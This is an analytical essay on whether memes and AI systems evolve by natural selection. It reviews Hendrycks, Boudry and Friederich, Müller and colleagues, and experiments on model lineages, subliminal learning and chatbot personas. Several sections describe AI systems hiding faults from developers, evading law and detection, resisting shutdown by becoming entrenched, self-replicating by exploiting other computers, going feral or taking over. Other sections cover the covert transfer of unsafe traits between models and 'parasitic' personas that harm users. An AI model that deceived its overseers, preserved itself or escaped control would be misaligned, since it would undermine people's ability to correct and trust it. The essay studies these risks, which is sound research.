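The study also found some signs of selection. Variants that contained the words "please post this as" were on average 2.6 times as common as other variants of the same meme. Variants with a taunt, such as a claim that 95% of readers won't copy the text but the 5% who care will, had 11 copies on average, compared with 7 for the others. Variants of the health care text also spread among people whom the original did not suit. On a scale from −2 for very liberal to 2 for very conservative, people who posted the original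 averaged −0.87. Those who posted that no one should be without a beer averaged 0.22, and those who posted that no one should die because "Obamacare" rations their care averaged 0.96.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the fit to the neutral model. Adamic and colleagues picked the phrases with the highest ratios from a very large number, which exaggerates those phrases' advantage. Older variants have also had more time to be copied, so an early variant that happened to contain "please post this as" would be common even if the phrase made no difference.

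The Facebook study comes closer to the conclusive case study that Edmonds asked for in 2002 than the work on Usenet or urban legends does. It has a physical copying mechanism outside the mind, with few errors but some variation, and some of its lineages are ten or more copies long, though Adamic and colleagues had to infer each parent from similarity and timing. Its numbers closely fit a neutral model from population genetics, which is evidence that most variants had no advantage over one another. Edmonds also wanted success to depend, over a long period, on an identifiable advantage, and the evidence for that is thin. Some variants were adapted to conservatives and beer drinkers, but people wrote those versions on purpose for an audience they knew, and the study doesn't show how much of the change came from their inventions and how much from selection among them.

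Facebook's records would have allowed a direct test. A researcher could have taken two variants posted in the same week to similar numbers of friends, counted how many of those friends copied each one, and used the difference to predict the variants' shares a month later. The chain letters in the collection would have been good candidates. In one, the threat is that a dead girl with a knife will appear by the bed of anyone who doesn't pass it on. Nobody obviously gains from that text, so finding that versions with the threat were copied more than versions without it would have been some of the first real evidence for the memeticists' claim that a text can spread for its own benefit.

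## Claims that AI systems evolve by selection, 2023 to 2026

On Facebook, computers did the copying, but people chose which texts to copy. Blackmore has suggested that machines may take over the choosing too. Genes produced people who could imitate, and imitation produced memes. She thinks digital technology, itself a product of memes, could produce a third replicator in the same way.

Susan Blackmore first used the name "temes", then changed it to "tremes" because it caused confusion. A treme is digital information that machines copy, vary and select without human control. Like a selfish gene, it would spread whatever its effect on people, other animals or the machines themselves. In 2018 Blackmore wrote that tremes might already be emerging as computers, phones and servers copied information. Her definition also requires machines to vary and select that information. A server copies emails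 without help, but a person usually writes them and decides who receives them.

Blackmore and Dennett also disagreed about whether culture was becoming more Darwinian. Blackmore thinks it has in some ways, because factories and computers, like cooks with a recipe, now copy from a master version. Dennett thought it was becoming less Darwinian, because people increasingly design things instead of copying them unthinkingly. Blackmore allows that both changes may be happening at once, and AI models are a good example. A computer can make almost perfect copies of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves), while engineers decide what to change in the next version.

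### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that selection will shape AI systems because they meet Lewontin's conditions. His argument doesn't require a third replicator. He concludes that, because selection usually produces selfish behavior, the most influential future AI systems will probably be selfish, and people could lose control to them.

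He expects variation among AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, because armies, companies and private users will adapt models to their own needs. Inheritance, which he calls retention, can come from copying an earlier system, modifying it or imitating its behavior. Even developers who train a model from scratch reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before. He also expects people to copy and use some systems more than others.

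Hendrycks defines fitness as the degree to which a system propagates, which leaves open what to count. The numbers of a model's copies, its users and the rival products that imitate it can change independently, like the numbers of potters and pots in the invented village.

He avoids the memeticists' long search for a unit by pointing out that the Price equation requires only that each version resemble the one before, not that it be copied or reproduced. Strictly, the equation doesn't require resemblance either, since it holds by definition. But if new versions did not resemble old ones at all, the transmission term would cancel whatever selection achieved, so the degree of resemblance matters.

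In one of Hendrycks's scenarios, some companies tell their agents not to break the law, and others tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second group of agents has more options and should do better. Suppose half of all agents are in this group, and each is the basis for 1.2 new agents on average, compared with 1.0 for each law-abiding agent. If inheritance is perfect, the share of agents that break the law rises from 50% to about 55% in one generation. If safety training removes the habit from 30% of the agents that would have inherited it, the share falls to 38%. The habit eventually dies out if training removes it from more than one in six of them in each generation. These numbers are invented, and Hendrycks has no estimates of the real ones.

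He expects this evolution to be fast, because several generations of AI systems could fit into a few minutes. Shorter generations do speed up selection, as Lewontin noted. But a program rewritten a thousand times an hour goes through a thousand generations of selection only if something compares the versions that often. If a company needs a week to find out which version works better, it can select among its versions only once a week.

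### Memes as a precedent

Hendrycks uses memes to show that Darwin's logic applies outside biology. Europeans once taught one another alchemy, kept the ideas that best helped them understand materials, and ended up with chemistry. Web browsers also evolved, with Chrome spreading as Internet Explorer died out. He also cites Nazism, an ideology that spread from Hitler to millions of Germans and led many of them to their deaths.

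In the first two cases people kept what was useful to them, which Boyd and Richerson would call content bias. Only Nazism fits the memeticists' claim that a meme can spread at its carriers' expense. The evidence for it is weak in a familiar way, because Hendrycks starts with an ideology he knows spread and does not compare it with extremist movements that failed. He also does not separate its appeal from the power of the government that imposed it.

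### Why selfish systems might win

Hendrycks calls behavior selfish if it increases an agent's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would become rarer as the killers' genes spread.

He expects something similar among AI systems. If one system is easy to switch off and another is so tied into a company's daily work that switching it off is inconvenient, the second is more likely to survive. A system may also spread because it seems useful when it isn't. Developers train models by rewarding the answers that people believe are right, so a model can do well by telling people what they expect to hear.

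This definition of selfishness is very broad. Hendrycks writes that an AI system that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly without intent. The definition would also cover a mechanical loom that replaces a weaver. The danger he warns of comes from agents that deceive people and seek power, and a system can become common without doing either.

He also writes that an AI system that does not preserve itself is, by definition, less likely to propagate. That doesn't follow, because if customers prefer agents they can easily switch off, developers will make more copies of those. We have to observe which kind spreads.

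Selection can favor helping others in several ways, but Hendrycks argues that these would not protect people from AI systems. Animals return favors as long as both sides gain, but systems far more capable than people would get little in return. Selection can also favor helping relatives, but AI systems would be more closely related to one another than to us. Groups that cooperate can beat groups that don't, but he argues that AI-only groups would do better than mixed ones once people had nothing to add.

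He accepts that people might keep control over which AI systems are fittest, but thinks this unlikely unless they take deliberate steps, because companies and armies that hold back would lose to those that don't. His remedies include safety research, regulation, and alliances of AI systems that restrain any system that seeks too much power.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Boudry, the philosopher who studied witch hunts with Hofhuis, is not hostile to the idea of memes.

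Boudry and Friederich start from a framework that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith set out in 2009. Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree and places each population in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how faithfully individuals are copied, whether small changes in a trait make small differences to fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Clear cases of natural selection lie in one region of this space. Empires lie far from that region because they can grow at each other's expense without clearly reproducing. Most computer viruses are also far from it because they copy themselves but don't mutate.

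Boudry and Friederich think the development of AI also differs from the clear cases of selection. Companies borrow from competitors, so lines of descent become tangled. New versions can differ greatly from old ones, and engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. The most important difference, they argue, is that people with foresight decide which versions to keep.

They compare this with the breeding of animals. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates, but AI systems are fully domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4, for example, did not produce its successor by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

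Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that Hendrycks shifts between two senses of "natural selection". He shows that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, which cover breeding by people as well as selection in the wild. But his evidence that selection produces selfish creatures comes from selection without a breeder. Dogs also underwent selection in Lewontin's sense, and people made many of them meek by killing the aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich report that an appendix to Hendrycks's paper sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. They agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but argue that it affects which traits selection favors.

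The objection is right about the logic of Hendrycks's argument, but as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, it does not show that domesticated AI will be safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

They make a similar point about selfish replicators. It is simpler to say that people breed cocker spaniels because they like floppy ears than to say that the dogs' genes trick people into breeding them by producing floppy ears. Thinking about what benefits a gene or a meme is useful mainly when nobody is choosing on purpose. This partly answers Edmonds's request for a theory of when that way of thinking helps. It is hard to apply to his nursery rhymes, though, because parents choose a rhyme without thinking about why it is easy to remember.

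### Selection that nobody planned

Darwin described a middle case, unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like without planning to change the breed. Markets can work this way. If each company makes its product a little more engaging, they may all end up with products none of them wanted.

Boudry and Friederich answer that competition doesn't always make products more dangerous. Flying became safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. Nuclear power also became safer, despite predictions that competition would erode its standards.

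They accept that AI has far more uses than a reactor, and that engineers don't understand the inner workings of the systems they build. But farmers bred plants for thousands of years without knowing about genes, and the results sometimes surprised them, as when varieties of potato turned poisonous.

The potato example weakens the reassurance, because the farmers controlled reproduction and still got a trait they didn't want. They could at least discover the poison by eating the potatoes, and passengers can choose safer airlines because crashes are widely reported. But people cannot select against a fault in an AI system until they notice it.

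A capable system might hide its faults because it understands what its developers are looking for. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already have selfish goals to protect, so deception can't explain how selfishness first arose. They argue that selection could build up selfishness only if the deception lasted for many generations, each slightly more selfish than the one before, without developers responding, and they know of no good reason to expect that. Still, selfish tendencies could arise by accident in training, and if developers removed only the ones they could see, the hidden ones would be copied.

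Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one condition. They would expect AI systems to evolve drives for dominance and self-preservation if the systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations. They call this "going feral", the term for domesticated animals that escape and breed on their own.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels wrote in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about evolvable AI, meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve by selection. According to the abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, such systems may soon emerge from current trends.

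Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two ways AI systems could evolve by selection. In breeder selection, which Boudry and Friederich call domestication, people set the criteria and control reproduction. In ecosystem selection, the criteria arise from an open environment and nobody controls reproduction. Szathmáry is known for his work on major transitions in evolution, such as the step from single cells to many-celled organisms. In an announcement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, he warned that evolvable AI could bring another such transition, in which AI would replace or at least dominate humans.

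Their evidence on ecosystem selection includes experiments with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves inside a computer. In Tierra, a system that the ecologist Tom Ray designed, such programs compete for memory and processor time, and copying errors produce mutants. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that shorter programs, which copied themselves faster, spread first. Then parasites appeared, which needed other programs to reproduce, followed by parasites of the parasites and programs immune to them. Some programs eventually cooperated.

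Tierra shows that selection can produce parasites that nobody designed. But Ray's programs could copy themselves from the start and did little else, whereas people usually decide when to run another copy of an AI model. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what could happen once AI systems reproduced on their own, but it provides little evidence about how likely they are to start.

Another system, Avida, mixes the two kinds of selection. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that Avida's programs copy themselves, but researchers can reward them for tasks such as adding two numbers by giving them extra processor time, which lets them copy themselves faster. People set some of the criteria but don't control each act of reproduction. A company would be in a similar position if it let its agents copy themselves and bought computing time only for those that earned money.

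The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from borrowing in AI. Boudry and Friederich argue that it tangles the lines of descent and makes AI less Darwinian. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares it to bacteria acquiring genes for antibiotic resistance from other lineages, without waiting for the right mutation. On that view, a language model might work out which function it needs to survive and then find the code for it. The bacteria show that moving away from the clear Darwinian cases can make a population evolve faster.

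### Boudry's response

Boudry answered the paper point by point in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Quillette published a version of the essay in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He agrees that blind selection among AI systems would be dangerous but denies that AI is close to it.

Much of the disagreement concerns the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see as a step toward ecosystem selection. It keeps an archive of programs that write code, picks one, and has a language model produce a new version, which it tests and may add to the archive. The programs also get better at improving themselves. Boudry points out that researchers chose the tests, which are fixing software bugs and solving coding problems. This is breeder selection by the definitions Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give.

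The paper also objects that animal breeders changed mostly superficial traits, such as fur color or the taste of milk, whereas breeders of AI will select for intelligence and so close the gap that lets people stay in control. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player and are no harder to control. That is true, but chess programs can only play chess. A system that can write software and use the internet has abilities that could help it escape control, whether or not it wants to.

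Another objection is that nobody has central control over AI. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify the model, and users may select for engagement or for skill at evading filters even if the company selected for obedience. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, with many breeders, as when thousands of medieval farmers each chose their own seed. Varied breeders would also push AI in different directions, which makes it less likely that one selfish type would take over. That argument depends on the breeders wanting different things. If most of them want a product that people can't stop using, their choices will push AI in the same direction, as happened with cigarettes.

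Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody releases them. He accepts that attempts to remove them would favor the ones hardest to remove, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. But he expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe, because computer viruses have never won outright, parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and biological viruses often become less deadly.

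The myxoma virus became milder in Australia, but Lewontin's explanation was that it needed living rabbits to spread. Boudry's precedent therefore applies only as long as feral AI systems need people to run the power stations and data centers. Boudry mentions an exception, the large animals that humans drove to extinction, and expects people to train well-behaved AI systems to hunt the feral ones.

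### The exchange of July 2026

The journal published a shorter version of Boudry's criticism with *Reply to Boudry*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can also go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, developers can judge them only by their behavior, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests will find no failure about 90% of the time, but a million uses a day will produce about ten failures a day.

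In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that developers may have to judge AI systems from the outside, but says that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years. The comparison leaves out scale, since a dog with a rare fault may bite one person, while a rare fault in a popular model is present in every copy.

Müller and colleagues also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They say these abilities did not evolve but make a transition to ecosystem selection possible. Selection would also require the copies to last and to meet Lewontin's conditions, including differences in reproductive success.

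Boudry makes this last condition central. A moth whose wings mimic something else really deceives birds, because how many descendants it has depends on whether the trick works. He argues that a language model which seems to deceive people is only imitating human writing, and that its propagation does not depend on whether it succeeds.

That conflicts with Boudry's earlier essay, in which he argued that deception harms a model's fitness because companies retrain models that deceive and select against the behavior. But deception that users rarely notice may give a model more descendants if companies build their next model from the one that users rate most highly.

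Boudry supports his opponents' proposal to ban the release of AI agents that replicate themselves, but he rejects their appeal to the precautionary principle, because refusing a new technology can also lead to deaths. His example is the suspension of AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over fears of blood clots, even though the disease itself caused far more clots.

### When AI systems do the breeding

Boudry and Friederich's reassurance depends on people deciding which AI systems reproduce. A breeder has to produce variants, judge them and choose which to keep. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model already produces the variants, while people supply the tests.

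*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) describes Continual Harness, a 2026 project in which an AI agent can revise its own instructions, skills and memory while it runs. These revisions can be combined with updates to the underlying model. Changes can therefore build up between human checks.

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems that improve themselves would choose their changes with foresight, so the selection would be no more blind than a human breeder's. This is a good answer to Hendrycks's claim that blind selection will make AI selfish. But breeders' foresight made dogs meek only because the breeders wanted meek dogs. If AI systems do the choosing, the result depends on what they choose for, which may not be what people want.

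The reassurance therefore gets weaker as AI takes over judging and choosing the variants. Letting AI produce them matters less, provided that people can still test them. The safety of an AI judge that applies human criteria depends on how good those criteria are and how well the judge spots faults.

### What the arguments took from memetics and its rival

Among these writers, only Blackmore's argument depends on a new replicator that evolves for its own benefit. Hendrycks took his examples from memetics but his reasoning from Lewontin and Price, and so concluded, as Henrich and Boyd had in 2002, that selection needs neither discrete units nor exact copies. Boudry and Friederich use Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's distinction between learning from parents and learning from others, and take the meme's point of view only where nobody is choosing deliberately. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask who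 controls reproduction, which is not part of Dawkins's definition of a replicator.

Most papers claiming that AI systems evolve by selection avoided the argument over units that occupied memeticists for twenty years, but they did not adopt the rival program's practice of measuring. In that program, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman followed their models with a survey that estimated how often children acquire a trait. Boudry and Friederich give an error rate for copying DNA but none for traits passed between AI models, and their evidence on competition comes from aircraft and reactors. Hendrycks supports his claim about selfishness with examples from lions and cuckoos. The experiments on digital organisms did measure selection, but in programs built for the purpose.

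Rana and Singh come closest to asking for data. They think the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use until someone turns it into thresholds a regulator can check. They would examine whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its changes persist and can be passed on, how new variants arise, what rewards some variants over others, and what the system can reach outside its own computer. They would also require developers of high-impact agents to record the descent of the agents' instructions, memories, tools and modified models. These records would show which version came from which, as Usenet's software showed which message each reply answered.

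## What AI systems inherit from one another, and how accurately

The records Rana and Singh want would show which version of an AI system came from which. They would also have to show what the newer version took from the older one, which could be a file of weights, a set of training data, a way of answering or a few paragraphs of text.

Edmonds's requirements are a test for each of these. He required a physical mechanism that copies a pattern many times, with few errors but some variation, and lineages that stay unbroken long enough for the pattern to adapt.

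| What passes on | How exact the copy is | Where variation comes from | Whether anyone can trace descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weights file | Exact | Nowhere, until somebody changes the file | Only from logs of downloads |
| A fine-tuned or merged model | Close, depending on how much training it gets | Further training, or mixing with another model | Often, if the developer names the parent |
| The behavior of a distilled model | Approximate | The student's own earlier training, and chance | Only if the developer names the teacher |
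| Training data and methods | Exact for files, loose for know-how | Engineers' decisions | Partly, from papers and shared code |
| Prompts and personas | Exact when people paste them, loose when a model rewrites them | Editing by people and models | Where posts carry dates or links |

### Copies of a file

A model's weights are stored in a file, and software can check a copy against the original digit by digit, so errors almost never survive. Dawkins's account of how accurately people copy ideas was open to question, but nobody doubts that computers can copy files accurately. When the copy is exact, the transmission term of the Price equation, which measures the average change between parent and offspring, is zero.

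Selection also needs variation, and exact copying produces none. Suppose people copy one of two models 1.2 times as often as the other. If the two start out equally common, the more popular model makes up 99% of all copies after 25 rounds. Almost no variation is then left for selection to act on, and the more popular model has not changed.

Exact copies also contain no evidence of their history. Biologists work out family trees from shared mutations, and scholars of old manuscripts do the same with shared copying mistakes, but identical files contain neither. A weights file has a better copying mechanism than Edmonds could have hoped for, and its lineage can last as long as people keep copying it, but it can't adapt until someone changes the weights.

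### Family trees on Hugging Face

Developers usually change a model's weights by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, for example on medical questions. They also quantize models, rounding the weights so that the model fits on a smaller computer, and merge models, combining the weights of two or more into one.

Many developers publish the results on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers the records of 1.86 million models there. A developer who uploads a modified model can name the model it came from, and the paper uses this information to join parents and children into family trees. One tree starts with a language model from IBM and contains 147 models in five generations. IBM's model has 18 children, 5 fine-tuned and 13 quantized. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned,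 have children of their own.

Some lines run to nearly 40 generations, but most are far shorter. Laufer and colleagues count about 191,000 models that developers made by fine-tuning another model. Of these, 79% came straight from a base model. The parents of the other 41,000 or so (21%) were themselves fine-tuned, and only 11,000 models (6% of the total) have a great-grandparent on record. Edmonds had warned about this pattern, in which many people copy one source and hardly anyone copies the copies. Downloads are similarly concentrated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models account for 21% of downloads on the site, and models modified two or more times for 7%.

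Laufer and colleagues measured inheritance by comparing the labels that accompany each model, such as its license, languages and task. They call these labels the model's DNA. Models in the same family had more similar labels than models picked at random. But across about 320,000 links between parent and child, the license differed in 15% and the task in 23%. If each generation changes independently at those rates, a license has a 44% chance of lasting through five generations, and a task 27%.

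The changes also had a direction. Laufer and colleagues found that siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. If children changed at random, the reverse would be true, because two siblings are separated by two sets of changes and a parent and child by only one. Siblings can end up more alike when they change in the same way. For example, Google's license for its Gemma models restricts how people may use them, and developers who modify Gemma often publish the result under a license without those restrictions. If they all did so, the siblings would match one another on this point and none would match the parent. Licenses generally moved from restrictive to permissive, and languages moved toward English.

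Morin's faulty photocopier, which darkens every page, would produce the same pattern. Software probably causes some of it. About 30% of the model cards (documentation pages) for derived models contain a phrase such as "automatically generated", so sibling models may look alike because their developers used the same tool.

A more serious problem is that labels can change independently of the model's weights. A new license counts as a mutation even if the weights are copied exactly, while heavy retraining doesn't count if the developer leaves the labels alone. Laufer and colleagues leave the weights to future work. Their trees also omit parents that developers did not declare, and they treat two sizes of the same company's model as separate families. Their figures of 15% and 23% are good estimates of how often labels change, but they don't measure how often a fine-tuned model loses its parent's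 abilities or faults.

Merging gives a model several parents, so Laufer and colleagues compare it to sexual reproduction. They left merges out of their study of resemblance and found them much rarer than other kinds of modification. They expect that if merges became common, nearly all the models on the site could end up in one connected family.

Fine-tuned models nearly meet Edmonds's requirement for a copying mechanism, because each starts as an exact copy of its parent and then changes. They meet his requirement for long lineages only in the minority of cases where a lineage continues past the first generation.

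### Preferences that pass through numbers

Distillation passes on behavior but not weights. Developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, often to give a small model some of the abilities of a large one.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that the student can pick up more than its developers intend. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers gave the teacher a system prompt, an instruction that comes before any conversation, telling it that it loved cats. They then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, threw out any answer that contained anything else, and trained the student on the rest. After this training, the student named cats as its favorite animal more often than before. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1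 models, but in the open model Qwen2.5-7B it worked only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the student and teacher starting from the same weights. Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps that bring its outputs closer to the examples. When two models share a starting point, steps that make the student's numbers more like the teacher's also tend to make the student more like the teacher in other ways. The researchers found no such transfer between models that started from different weights.

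Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this explanation in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using two families of small research models, Pythia and OLMo, whose training histories are public. They compared each student with control students whose teacher lacked the added preference, and counted the runs in which the student named the animal more often than every control did.

| What teacher and student had in common | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
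|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Design and data, but neither starting weights nor order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Not even the design (one Pythia, one OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A student can therefore pick up a preference without sharing the teacher's starting weights, but the effect is usually much weaker. The exact percentages depend on the training settings Tang and colleagues tried. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that sharing starting weights made even less difference. In eight comparisons, students from a separately trained model took on at least as much of the teacher's trait as students with the same starting weights. Its explanation is that models trained on similar text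 develop a similar structure in the part that turns internal calculations into words.

Students inherit their teachers' traits only approximately. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, gave teachers preferences for 16 animals. With 1,000 examples, the student's preference for the intended animal rose more than its preference for any alternative in only 2 of the 16 cases. A teacher that favored tigers could produce a student that favored lions, and one that favored dolphins could produce a student that favored whales. With 40,000 examples, the intended animal came out ahead in 14 cases. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) likewise found strong transfer between similar colors in a set of 30.

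The drift toward lions suggests that the student supplies much of the information. It learned about big cats in its original training, and the numbers only shift its preference among animals it already knows. People who copied Sperber's star also supplied most of it themselves. Tang and colleagues found that the signal can be very simple. They replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that kept only the frequency of each number, and the Pythia students still showed 40 to 92% of the effect. The OLMo students showed only 5 to 36%.

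The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student to favor wolves, which the untrained model named in 9% of its answers. The student named wolves in up to 50% of its answers when given the system prompt it had seen in training, but in only about 13% without a system prompt. The effect vanished when they trained all of the student's weights instead of only a small set of added ones, though Tang and colleagues did get it with full training in a Pythia model.

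More worrying traits can pass the same way. Dong and colleagues trained students on unrelated data from a teacher with an "evil" system prompt. Judges rated 2% of a control student's answers unsafe, compared with 34% for a student trained on 40,000 of that teacher's examples.

Distillation has a physical mechanism, but it makes far more errors than Edmonds wanted. These experiments cover only one step, from teacher to student, so they can't show how long a lineage would last. Researchers could find out by making each student the teacher of the next. If the preference faded after two or three steps, or every chain drifted to the same popular animal, selection would have little chance to build on small differences.

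### Models trained from scratch

A new model trained from scratch starts with random weights, so it inherits none of the older model's weights. It does inherit data, code, design and know-how. Engineers can reuse a dataset or a program exactly, but much of the know-how is in their heads, and they deliberately change it as they learn what works. Boyd and Richerson's guided variation describes this process better than any model of file copying.

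Copying a model's training recipe exactly does not reproduce the model. Researchers have trained several Pythia models with the same design and data but different starting weights and a different order of examples. A number sequence that passes on a preference within one of these models (97% in the table) usually fails to do so between two of them (19%).

AI models can resemble each other without one having inherited anything from the other. Companies collect text from many of the same websites, and *Channel Location* suggests that separately trained models can end up with similar internal structure as a result. Aunger similarly argued that people can think alike without having copied one another. A researcher who finds the same fault in two companies' models needs evidence that one company used the other's data or outputs before calling the fault inherited.

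Edmonds's criteria apply better to a dataset than to a model trained on it. Computers copy a dataset exactly, developers edit it, and researchers may be able to trace its published versions for years. A newly trained model draws on dozens of datasets and techniques, each with its own history, so it has no single lineage.

### Turtel's pattern within the weights

Turtel argues in *Darwin’s LLMs* that AI models are already evolving by natural selection. Turtel borrows Dawkins's distinction between replicators and vehicles, and identifies the replicator as the traits and patterns of weights that make a model more likely to be copied, rather than "the whole model".

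This definition has the same flaw as Wilkins's definition of a meme, because it rules out any replicator that doesn't affect a model's spread. A testable version would specify a pattern in advance and check whether it survives in the model's descendants.

Researchers can find such patterns. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Most of the student's preference for an animal came from a single direction of change in the adapter, provided the adapter wasn't too large. When they switched the adapter on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its system prompt, most of the preference for cats or eagles remained. This is better evidence for a physical unit than Delius had for memes, because the researchers could add or remove the pattern and watch the behavior change.

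Whether such a pattern is a replicator in its own right depends on whether it can spread separately from the rest of the model. When somebody copies a file, all the weights go together, so no pattern can become more common than the rest of the file. Williams treated a short stretch of chromosome as a unit because reproduction breaks up longer ones. Copying a file breaks up nothing, so by his rule the unit would be the whole file. Adapters are the best exception, since people can share one separately and attach it to many copies of the base model. Merging could also let one pattern spread without another from the same model, but merges are rare.

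Subliminal learning weakens the claim about weights, though Turtel uses it as evidence that traits could spread without copying a model. A preference can pass from a Pythia model to an OLMo model, whose weights are arranged differently, so the behavior reappears without the teacher's pattern of weights. Delius had allowed for this in memes, which could have different wiring in different brains. Turtel speaks of "traits and patterns of weights" as if they were one thing, but in this case a researcher would have to decide which to count.

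Turtel's claim therefore holds for adapters, and for parts of the weights that survive fine-tuning in some descendants but not others. Nobody can yet use the Hugging Face trees to check the second case, because the trees contain only labels.

### Texts that models retell

Language models also pass on text, and this is the form of AI inheritance closest to what memeticists studied. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) adapted the transmission chains that psychologists use with people. They gave a model a human-written text, gave its output to a fresh copy of the same model, and continued for 50 steps. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 1,800 chains.

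At every step they measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was. To find attractors, they drew a straight line that predicted a quality at the end of the chain from the same quality at the start:

final value = I + s × starting value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed point at I/(1 − s), which they call the position of the attractor. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. With the invented values I = 6 and s = 0.4, a text that starts with a difficulty of 20 reaches 14 after one chain, 11.6 after a second and 10.6 after a third, approaching 10. A text that starts at 5 rises toward 10.

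Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every model, instruction and quality. This was close to guaranteed, because any chain that gradually loses the qualities of its first text has an s below 1. The differences in strength are more informative. Attraction was strongest when the models had to continue a text and weakest when they had to rephrase it, and it was stronger for toxicity than for the other three qualities. Toxic texts quickly became harmless. The direction of change also depended on the model, with texts tending to get shorter in chains of GPT-3.5 and longer in chains of GPT-4o-mini.

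The texts after one step often poorly predicted the texts after fifty. With one of the instructions, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic. Perez and colleagues also compared two models with versions that had not been trained to follow instructions, and the training seemed to strengthen the attractor's pull toward harmless text.

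These chains are physical and every link is recorded, so they meet more of Edmonds's requirements than human legends and rumors do. But strong attraction erases the differences between texts, and selection would need those differences to persist. The measurements track how qualities such as length and politeness change, not how much of the original story survives, since two texts can match on those qualities and have nothing else in common. Each text has exactly one successor, as in Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar's chains, so the design rules out selection. All six models also date from 2024 or earlier.

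### Personas that users pass on

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes what looks like selection among texts outside the laboratory. After reading hundreds of Reddit accounts, Lopez reported that many users believed they had "awakened" a conscious persona in a chatbot, usually ChatGPT. The personas wrote about spirals, recursion and their own awareness. They encouraged users to post these writings, and some users gave up their earlier interests to do so. Lopez called the pattern parasitic where it harmed the user, for example by feeding false beliefs.

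The personas spread in several ways. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out such a persona in somebody else's chatbot. A "spore" is a longer file that describes one persona so that it can continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Users also posted long manifestos, some in the hope that developers would train future models on them. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later version of ChatGPT, and about half produced such a persona.

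Seeds correspond well to the recipe in Blackmore's distinction between copying a recipe and copying a soup. People paste the seed exactly, and each chatbot makes the persona afresh from the instructions. Seeds therefore have a copying mechanism that would satisfy Edmonds, and they vary whenever a user or a chatbot rewrites them.

It is much less clear that copying explains why the personas are alike. Lopez notes that the main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases, since users were upset to find what they took for their own insights on other people's pages. The timing also suggests that the similarity comes from the model. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise around the start of April, soon after an update to ChatGPT. Cases declined in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the version behind most of them, though it soon brought that version back.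 If one model tends to produce spirals for anyone who asks about its inner life, thousands of people will get spirals without copying each other. Dennett had the same worry about human culture, where people can invent similar things independently.

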